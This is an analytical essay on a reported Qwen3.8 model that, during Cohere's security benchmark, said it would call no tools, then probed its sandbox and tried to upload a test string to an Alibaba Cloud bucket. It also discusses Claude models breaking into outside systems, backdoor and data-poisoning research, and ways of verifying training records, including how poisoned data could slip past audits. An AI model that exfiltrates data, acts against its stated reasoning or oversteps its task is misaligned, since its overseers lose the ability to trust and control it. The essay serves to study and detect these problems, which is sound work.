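Alibaba had released the weights of the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in August, and KIberblick put its downloads at more than three million by late October. Companies often choose open-weight models because they believe their data can't leave if they run the weights on their own servers. Cohere presented the incident as a warning against that belief.

Cohere had given the model a task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a standard file-transfer program, and then runs it.

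In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would not call any tools. It also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, according to an account in The Register that KIberblick cites. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the machine's network settings. Finally, it issued a curl command to upload a short test string to a storage bucket, a named container for files, at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.

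Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, so no data got out. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the attempted upload contained only the test string. The model did not include the folder listing or network settings it had just read.

Cohere says this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, and that the model wrote a correct detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere calculates that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still produce up to 100 such calls. That estimate assumes the behaviour is as common in ordinary work as it was in Cohere's tests.

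A single re-run without an upload is very weak evidence against a rare habit. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. However, that rate is an average over many different tasks, and the rate on this task could be much higher. If a tester ran this prompt 1,000 times without an upload, they could be 95% confident that the rate for this prompt is below about 0.3%.

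### From 4% to 92%

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere used prefilling, giving the model the beginning of its own recorded output and an unfinished command, then sampling hundreds of continuations. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing*, reports that in 23% to 36% of them the model wrote the address from which servers in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, but acknowledged that the result didn't prove intent. All three clouds use the same address, and it is common in writing about security, so a model could easily produce it during a security task without anyone having planted the behaviour.

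Cohere then extended the unfinished command with an option that saves a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Any competent coding model would probably supply an address here, because a command to save a download needs something to download.

It is more interesting which addresses the model chose. Hosts on a watchlist that Cohere had drawn up rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most frequent was an Alibaba file service. If all these figures are shares of all continuations, the watchlist's share of the addresses was

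0.5 / 4 ≈ 13% before the change, and 23 / 92 = 25% after it.

The 46-fold rise occurred because the model wrote addresses 23 times as often, as expected with the added option, and each address was about twice as likely to be on the watchlist.

Critics told TechCrunch that supplying the start of a network command had steered the model towards the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without this help. Both points seem right, since tests that supply the start of a command can't show how often the model would start an upload by itself, or explain an attempt that came before them.

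### Sixty-four replays

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published a log of the original run and a script for replaying it. A researcher who had been sceptical reviewed the material and told TechCrunch it was strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses. The researcher found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

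On 29 October, the security company Check Point described its own test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), Check Point replayed the recorded command 64 times, each time stopping just before the destination and letting the model fill it in. The model produced 52 different hosts. Some looked like machines on a local network, and others were not valid addresses.

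This is good evidence against a backdoor that always sends data to one address. The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays. A weaker preference for one host is still possible. The count may also exaggerate the variety, because cloud companies commonly give each customer's bucket its own host name, so many hosts can belong to one company. An Alibaba Cloud host was the most common among the addresses the model generated in Cohere's tests, but KIberblick notes that Amazon and Microsoft hosts appeared too.

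Check Point also started some replays from earlier in the log. The model had checked whether the machine had curl and wget, another transfer program. Swapping the order of those two names changed how often the model later wrote a curl command that used the network.

Check Point acknowledges that all the replays begin after the model has started using a tool. As Wes points out, they therefore cannot show how often a fresh request for a detection rule would lead to an upload. To measure that, someone would have to run the original task many thousands of times, without prefilling, in an isolated sandbox.

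### What four explanations predict

Someone may have planted the behaviour. It may be a habit left over from training environments, the simulated computers on which developers train agents. The model may simply have made up a web address, as language models often make up citations. Or the investigation may have produced the pattern it was looking for. These explanations lead to different expectations:

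| Explanation | Frequency | Destination | Trigger | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | High with the trigger, almost zero without it | A working address that the planter controls | A specific condition | Likely, if the planter wants to avoid discovery |
| Training habit | Rare, but higher in tasks like those in training | Places used in training, perhaps misremembered | A loose resemblance to training | None intended |
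| Invented address | As high as the rate of commands that need an address | Varied, often nonexistent | Any such command | None |
| Effect of the investigation | High with prefilling, almost zero without it | Whatever fits the supplied text | The supplied text | None |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Making up addresses would explain the destination but not why the model began an upload that nobody had requested. The investigation can explain Cohere's high percentages but not the original attempt. Only the first two explanations cover the whole incident.

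The low frequency counts somewhat against a planted behaviour. If the task had contained the trigger for a reliable backdoor, the re-run should have set it off again. But the trigger could have appeared only in the original run, or the backdoor could be unreliable. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor in the largest agent worked about 7% of the time after further training. A single re-run would miss a backdoor like that about 93% of the time.

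The Beijing address attracted the most attention, but it hardly helps to determine whether the upload behavior was planted or learned as a habit in training. A developer might well use its own cloud to collect data, but agents trained on that cloud might also reproduce its address out of habit. Franzen quotes the AI developer Eugene Cheah, who asked whether a future Cohere model that generated code pointing to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

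It matters more whether anyone could have received the data. On the day Cohere published its post, VentureBeat queried the bucket and got an error indicating that it did not exist. This fits an invented or misremembered name better than a working collection point. However, someone could have deleted the bucket after the test. Alibaba Cloud should be able to check whether the bucket ever existed and who owned it, but that means relying on the company under suspicion.

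Some reports from other users also suggest that the behavior is a habit learned in training. In August, a post on the forum Hacker News described a Qwen3.8 model that produced signed Alibaba Cloud storage links nobody had asked for. In September, an agent project logged eleven attempts to fetch addresses on one Alibaba host. A signed link contains a code that the cloud service computes from a secret key. A model without the key can only copy such a link or imitate its appearance, so the August model had probably seen many of them in training. Both reports came before Cohere's tests, so Cohere's methods cannot have caused them. But they involve links and downloads, which are less worrying than an agent uploading data.

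Nobody has published a condition that reliably makes the model start an upload. Check Point's result with the swapped program names suggests that small, meaningless changes affect how often it does. A planted trigger can also be meaningless, but a working one would usually switch the behaviour on or off, whereas the frequency of a habit could easily shift a little with the wording.

The best argument for concealment is that the model's reasoning didn't match its actions. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have expected no tool calls. But the same reasoning referred to a conversation that never happened, which looks more like confusion than a cover story. The upload command also appeared undisguised in Cohere's log. Cohere's advice that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary" applies whether the model was concealing its actions or was confused.

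Several developers thought the model was only carrying out its assigned task. To write a rule that detects a suspicious transfer, an analyst might first make a harmless transfer and see what the logs record. This would explain the test string, but as Franzen notes, it explains the upload less well, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running the script.

The most plausible explanation is that training left the model with a habit of moving files through Alibaba's cloud, and that the model invented the bucket's name or reproduced a real one incorrectly. *Let It Flow*, an earlier paper by Alibaba's own researchers, describes a precedent in which an agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address during training. Cohere suggests that the model may have learned from agent logs that Alibaba had not cleaned properly. There is very little evidence that the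 behaviour was planted, but the tests so far would not have ruled out someone who planted it carefully, using varied addresses and a low success rate.

### Tests that could still help

The explanations differ most over what the model would have done after a successful upload, but the sandbox blocked the attempt. Constantin reports that the model also checked whether its upload had worked. The harmless test string is consistent with a leftover habit, but a cautious data thief might also send one first to test the connection. Researchers could put a fake storage server inside the sandbox that accepts the string, then place some invented secrets on the machine. If the model returned to its detection rule, planting would look even less likely. If it began to upload the secrets, the case would be much more serious, though it would still not be clear who had taught it to do so.

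Comparing Qwen with other models would also help, but as of late October nobody had published results from the same test for Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI's open models or Cohere's own models. If Llama also completed the prefilled commands with suspicious hosts, the prefilling would explain much of the result. If other models uploaded test strings without prompting, but to their own makers' clouds, that would be strong evidence of a habit learned in training. If only Qwen made such uploads, Alibaba's training would be the likely cause, but Alibaba could still have caused the behavior by accident.

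Because the weights are public, researchers could also compare the model's activations with those of another company's model, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen. The prompts would need to cover file transfers and security work. The comparison could show that these subjects affect Qwen unusually, but a habit from training might produce the same difference as a backdoor.

### What Cohere and Alibaba stand to gain

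Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers and would benefit if governments became more wary of free Chinese models. Bot Mutiny points out that Cohere's post promotes the company's own models as auditable, and that the test came from Cohere Cyber, its newly created security business. In the post, Cohere also asks governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers.

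This is a good reason to check Cohere's account, especially its choice of what to publish. Cohere released one log, which ends before the result of the upload command, so outsiders cannot verify the rate of one in 100,000 or see whether other unusual calls went elsewhere. If the model had tried to send files to Amazon just as often, a post about Beijing would have been misleading.

Cohere's founders have a commercial interest in calling the attempted upload deliberate, but they have been cautious about doing so. Co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and that Cohere had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training. Another co-founder, Nick Frosst, said it was unclear whether the behaviour was an unintended result of training.

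Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. A company that had planted a backdoor would have reason to say nothing, but so would one that was still investigating or didn't want to draw attention to a rival's claims. A denial would not have settled much either. Alibaba could contribute far more by searching its training logs for agents that uploaded test strings to storage buckets. *Let It Flow* describes tracing an agent's connections through a similar comparison of logs, so such a search is feasible at Alibaba.

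### DeepSeek's insecure code

CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 offers much better evidence of a hidden behaviour than the Qwen incident. Cohere reported one unprompted upload in detail, while CrowdStrike compared large numbers of coding answers to prompts with and without politically sensitive words, a comparison that an outsider with the same model can repeat.

In CrowdStrike's tests, mentioning an industrial control system in Tibet made vulnerable answers about 1.4 times as common, an increase of about one answer in every twelve. By comparison, the trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agents multiplied vulnerabilities by up to five. Someone who wanted to sabotage Tibetan infrastructure would probably want a stronger effect, so CrowdStrike's guess that the insecure code was a by-product of political training seems reasonable.

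CrowdStrike also found a mismatch between reasoning and action in DeepSeek-R1. When a request involved Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused to write the code in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. DeepSeek may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but the refusals were visible to the user. Qwen's mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of deceit, since a model's actions can differ from its reasoning even when it hides nothing.

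CrowdStrike's study is relevant to Qwen mostly for its method. Researchers could take a few hundred security tasks, change one feature at a time, such as the mention of curl or the language of the prompt, and count unprompted uploads. For a behaviour as rare as Cohere reports, this would take an enormous number of runs unless some feature made uploads much more frequent. Finding such a feature would also show what the behaviour depends on.

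### When a company investigates its own model

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Judged by behaviour alone, this was worse than Qwen's attempt to upload a harmless test string, which never left the sandbox.

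Anthropic gave an explanation that an outsider would have struggled to reach. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it reported that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

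An outsider who had seen only the package in the repository would not have known about the instructions or the configuration mistake, and might reasonably have suspected an attack by a person, a planted behaviour or a model acting on its own. In Qwen's case, Cohere could rule out many outside causes because it controlled the prompt and the sandbox. But it didn't train the model, so it could not look for the origin of the habit.

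Anthropic's explanation has the same weakness as xAI's explanation of Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views: the company was assessing its own product. Its conclusion that the models were misaligned is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more believable. Still, a company that had planted a behaviour could publish a similar report and blame recklessness. Outsiders would need to see the training records as well as the company's account of them.

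### What the US government has done

The US government was concerned about backdoors in Chinese models well before the Qwen incident. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, to evaluate the risks of using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, including possible backdoors and other malicious behaviour.

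CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their work. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

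CAISI's findings are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from sensitive systems, but none of them is evidence of a backdoor. A model that obeys hostile instructions is dangerous, but anyone can exploit that weakness, and it may just reflect less safety training. Although the political narratives may well result from deliberate training, they appear openly in the model's answers.

Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026, the week before Cohere published its post, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. A government can justify such an order without proving that anyone planted a backdoor, because it only has to decide that the risk is not worth taking. Wes similarly recommends that companies using Qwen not give the model broad powers to act until someone has investigated further, though he says the evidence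 does not prove a backdoor.

Restrictions that name a company are easier to apply to its apps and online services than to its model weights. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and an agency could use one without knowing its origin. If that model had inherited the upload behaviour, replacing Alibaba-branded products would not remove the behaviour. Blocking agents from contacting any address their task does not require would stop the upload whatever the model's origin. KIberblick and Cohere both recommend this, and it works equally well whether or not Alibaba planted the behaviour.

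## Checking a record of how a model was trained

Cohere's tests of Qwen couldn't show where its tendency to upload came from. Alibaba's training records might, if they were genuine. But a developer that planted a behaviour has a reason to leave the relevant examples out of the dataset it hands over.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term "proof of training data" for a method that would let an honest developer convince an outside verifier that a certain dataset produced a certain set of weights, and would keep a dishonest developer from doing so falsely. They present their tests as a first proposal, without a mathematical guarantee.

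### What the developer hands over

The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Developers routinely save checkpoints during large training runs anyway. The training between two checkpoints is called a segment.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier re-runs only a few segments. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the listed data with the listed settings, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, for reasons explained below, so the verifier accepts the segment if

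‖*v* − *w*‖ / ½(‖*v* − *u*‖ + ‖*w* − *u*‖) < *ε*

where *u* is the starting checkpoint, *w* is the developer's next checkpoint and *v* is the verifier's own result. The bars measure the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the ratio is 0.05. The limit *ε* has to be large enough to let honest developers pass.

A dishonest developer could also work backwards from a backdoored model to find a harmless dataset that seems to lead to it, for example by choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random numbers from the dataset itself. They hash each training example, producing a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. These hashes, together with one number that the developer picks, determine the starting weights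 and the order of the data. If the developer later swapped one example, the order would change completely and the checkpoints would no longer fit it.

This rule should also make it harder to plant the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which depend on tampering with a network's random numbers.

### Recently seen text is easier to predict

Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to all of them. They use the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly and low when it predicts it well. A model usually has a slightly lower loss on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

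*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*

They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. On average, each segment's data scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the score then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a public family of models, which they tested at sizes up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

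Checking 1% of the data in this way, along with the random numbers, cost 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The re-runs cost extra. The team simulated several kinds of cheating:

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Presents the start of one run and the end of another as a single run, which hides the second run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
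| Invents checkpoints to smooth out that jump | The invented checkpoints don't predict their own segment's data unusually well |
| Skips some of the data it lists | Too many of the listed examples show no improvement |
| Trains on data it doesn't list | A re-run of the segment ends at different weights |

Someone who wants to hide a planted behaviour would most likely leave some of the training texts out of the record. The loss test can't detect this, because the verifier can't measure the loss on texts it doesn't have. Re-running a segment of the training did reveal extra programming text amounting to 5% of that segment's data. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, so the verifier knew where to look.

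But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions of data, including those that insert backdoors. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights.

### The odds of re-running the right segment

Suppose that a developer altered 5 of 1,000 segments and that a verifier re-runs 100, chosen at random. The chance that it misses all five is

(900/1000) · (899/999) · (898/998) · (897/997) · (896/996) ≈ 0.59

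so it tests at least one altered segment about 41% of the time. To raise this to 95%, it would have to re-run 450 segments, nearly half of the original training. If the developer altered only one segment, 100 re-runs would include it 10% of the time.

The verifier also has to notice the alteration. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, to plant a simple backdoor. If their largest training run were divided into 1,000 segments, each would have 260 million tokens. A developer who put all 250 documents into one segment would add only 0.16% to its data, and the verifier would probably never re-run that segment. If the developer instead put one document into each of 250 segments, the verifier would almost certainly re-run some of them, but each would contain just 1,680 undeclared tokens. The 5% addition that Choi and colleagues detected was about 25 million tokens,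 nearly 60 times as many as in all 250 documents.

More complex behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, seem to need far more training examples, and those examples should be harder to leave out of a record unnoticed.

A developer may not need to falsify the record. If it lists the poisoned examples among billions of others, every re-run will match, because the record is true. The verifier then knows it has the real dataset, but someone has to find the poisoned examples in it, and monitors that read training data can miss examples that look harmless. A verified record would still help if the behaviour were discovered later, because the developer could no longer swap the dataset for a cleaner one.

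A more basic problem is that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, according to Choi and colleagues. The rule for the random numbers needs a dataset that exists before training starts, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. But a record of such training would be especially useful for telling a planted behaviour from a by-product, like the Alibaba agent's outside connection.

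A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from deliberate evasion, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, or an honest party could be accused over a bug.

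Choi's verifier also sees the developer's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes doing the partial re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, rounded to 101. Different graphics processors (GPUs) split up the same sum differently, and the resulting rounding differences grow over a long training run.

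*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes training the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Each type could reproduce its own results exactly, but the final weights differed between types. Choi's test therefore needs the limit *ε*, which gives a dishonest developer room to hide a small change.

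Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences as follows:

1. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. The differences between GPUs are so small that both parties usually round to the same number.
2. Sometimes the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded any result close to a boundary.
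3. The auditor repeats the training on its own GPUs and follows the recorded direction wherever it would have rounded the other way.
4. Both parties hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons are enough to find where the runs diverged.

This gave identical weights on every pair of GPU types, for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and for fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step.

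With an exact match, the verifier no longer needs *ε*, and one undeclared document would almost certainly change the hash. A developer who spread 250 documents over 250 segments would then be very likely to fail a check of 100 segments. Putting them all in one segment would still escape detection 90% of the time, unless the auditor repeated the entire run, as Srivastava's auditor does. A developer might also try to steer the model by choosing which way to round. Srivastava and colleagues think a developer couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way, but they leave the wider effects of this manipulation to future research.

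An auditor can more easily repeat a training run exactly with the same hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system gives identical results from end to end when a run is repeated. DeepSeek could, in principle, let an outsider with the same machines repeat parts of its training exactly.

### Checking while the model trains

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept small differences but measure them more carefully. They compare gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the weights. They first repeat honest training on various GPUs to learn how much the gradients normally differ, and treat any larger difference as suspicious. They also simulated an attacker who knew these limits and tried to change the model's behaviour without exceeding them. The attacker failed in every setting, but the same attack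 got past a memorisation test like Choi's in at least one. The checks added 14.3% to the computation.

The method is meant for a customer who supplies the data and pays someone else to train a model on it. A frontier developer chooses its own data, so the method could show that the developer followed its stated plan, but not that the plan was harmless.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, and repeat a random 1% of the updates while training continues. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19%. They report that the method is nearly certain to detect undeclared data in any amount large enough to meaningfully poison the model.

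However, they spread the undeclared data evenly over the training run. If it affects *k* updates, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

1 − 0.99*ᵏ*

which is about 92% for 250 updates but only 1% for a single update. Each update in Choi's GPT-2 experiment used 491,520 tokens, enough to hold all 250 of Souly's poisoned documents. It is unclear whether such a concentrated dose would plant a lasting backdoor, but a determined developer could try.

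The fast version of the system also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter a sealed program running on the developer's own computers. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of the system's intended uses, but it is a strong assumption to make about a developer suspected of planting a backdoor.

### What a chip can attest

Some processors can attest to the software they run. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, and an outsider can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. This proves that genuine hardware started with that exact software. If the software also recorded a hash of every data file it read, the attestation could help show which data went into the model. It doesn't show whether the software or the data is harmless.

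Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slowed training on eight Nvidia B200 processors by 10% to 13%. It slowed running a finished model by only about 1% to 3% when the system was well configured. They measured speed on a single machine and did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

That question matters a great deal when the suspect owns the machines. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one GPU would destroy the guarantee. Cankaya's design records network traffic between the machines and re-runs random samples of the work, so it doesn't depend on any chip that both sides would have to trust.

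### What a cryptographic proof certifies

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, which works like a hash and prevents the developer from changing them later. A proof of a training step then shows that the new weights are the result of applying the stated method to the committed weights and data. If the developer proves every step, a verifier doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer, and no step can go unchecked because it was left out of a sample.

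Proving that each training step was done as recorded still takes far too much computing time for frontier training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 10,000 steps would take 28 days on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. It also ties each step to a committed list of data sources and to rules about which data the developer may use.

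Such a proof could hide a poisoned example as effectively as it hides a trade secret. A verifier who sees only the commitment knows that the developer didn't change the dataset, but not what the dataset contains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that partly addresses this problem by letting an auditor request calculations on the committed data. For instance, the auditor could request a count of examples that mention copying model weights, but would have to think of the right calculation to request.

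Some proofs with "training" in their names certify much less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training took. Committing to the weights first stops the developer from preparing a special model for the audit, but a backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

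In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design could work for frontier models. The developer would commit to intermediate results during training, outside devices would record traffic between its machines, and an auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the extra cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable. They also estimate that a first usable version is about 36 months away. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, a group that includes several of the largest open-weight models.

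### What a signature certifies

A developer can sign a model by hashing its files and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would need less than 15 minutes to hash it.

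A signature, like a comparison with the developer's official copy, would expose later tampering but doesn't show that the original is harmless. If the developer or one of its engineers planted a backdoor before release, the signature will still be valid.

Hashing the training records has a similar limit. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that stores the list of documents used in each step and a commitment to the resulting weights. The ledger's checks show that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the training happened as they describe.

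### Fully open models

Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen publish the weights but usually not the training data, while developers of fully open models also publish the data, code and settings. If Qwen had been fully open, researchers could have searched its training data for storage addresses in Beijing and read the examples around them instead of waiting for Alibaba to answer questions.

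Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. The public can check this more easily than with a closed model by repeating the training, but the result may not match exactly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the pretraining of small models from DataDecide, a collection released by the research institute Ai2. The released checkpoints did not include the training settings, so the researchers recovered them from Ai2's scripts, but they couldn't match the type of GPU or the exact versions of the software libraries. When they repeated their own later training with the same base model and seed, the weights still differed between runs.

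An outsider could still apply Choi's loss test to a fully open model if the developer published enough checkpoints and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues did this with Pythia, whose developer, EleutherAI, had published both. They didn't need anyone's permission, which is the main advantage of full openness over the other methods here.

### Who can make a closed developer open its records

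Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, it can request the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers face fines if they don't respond or if they give incomplete or misleading answers.

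This wording is broad enough to cover training data but doesn't mention it. The Commission would have to say why it needed the data to assess compliance, and a developer could dispute the reason. A request for a few suspicious files would probably be easier to justify than one for the entire dataset.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says it can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Neither list includes training data, so the power to request information looks like the better way to get it.

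The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act might therefore not cover a model that a company used only internally, for example to help train its successor.

In Illinois, large frontier developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, and the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

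Whether that includes training data probably depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer says in its safety framework that it screens training data for poison, an auditor could reasonably ask to see the data and the screening results. If the framework doesn't mention poisoning, the developer could argue that the data is irrelevant. Nothing in these accounts of the law suggests that an auditor must re-run any training or check that the records are genuine.

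The state may not learn everything the auditor finds. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An auditor who found poisoned examples might therefore describe them in a passage that only the developer reads.

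## Reviewing the code and the people behind a training run

An auditor who has a developer's genuine training records still has to trust the software and AI models used in the training. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the programmers' version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

### A flaw missing from the source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one.

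Thompson first used a harmless example to show how something can disappear from the source code but stay in the binary. Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the code number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so the programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source code and builds a new version. That version accepts "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with "\v". Each compiler then passes the number on to the next, even though it no longer appears in the source code.

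Thompson hid a flaw in the same way. When his altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that let him log in as any user. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to that version. After building the altered compiler once, he could remove the alterations from the source code, and all later versions would still have them.

This source code contains no flaw for a reviewer to find. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a program they can't trust. He added that a flaw hidden even deeper, for instance in the instructions built into a processor, would be harder to find.

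According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, Thompson did try this on colleagues. One of them noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. This growth was caused by a bug in the planted flaw, which might otherwise have lasted much longer.

### Checking with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a more reliable test. It needs the suspect compiler's source code *s*, its binary *A*, and an unrelated compiler *T*. If *X*(*s*) means the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*, the test goes as follows:

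1. Check that the suspect compiler reproduces itself, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*.
2. Compile the source code with the unrelated compiler to get *B* = *T*(*s*).
3. Compile the source code again, this time with *B*, to get *C* = *B*(*s*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* will differ from *A* because *T* translates source code in its own way. But if *A* has no hidden alterations, *A* and *B* are two translations of the same program, so they should produce exactly the same output from the same input, and *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* were Thompson's compiler, *C* would differ from *A*, because *A* would contain the hidden alterations and *C* would not.

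*T* can be slow and can even have a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't interfere with this test in the same way as one in the suspect compiler. Compilation also has to give the same result every time. Wheeler proved that the method works under these conditions and tried it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source code, but someone still has to check the source code for anything harmful.

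### Can a second AI model do the same job?

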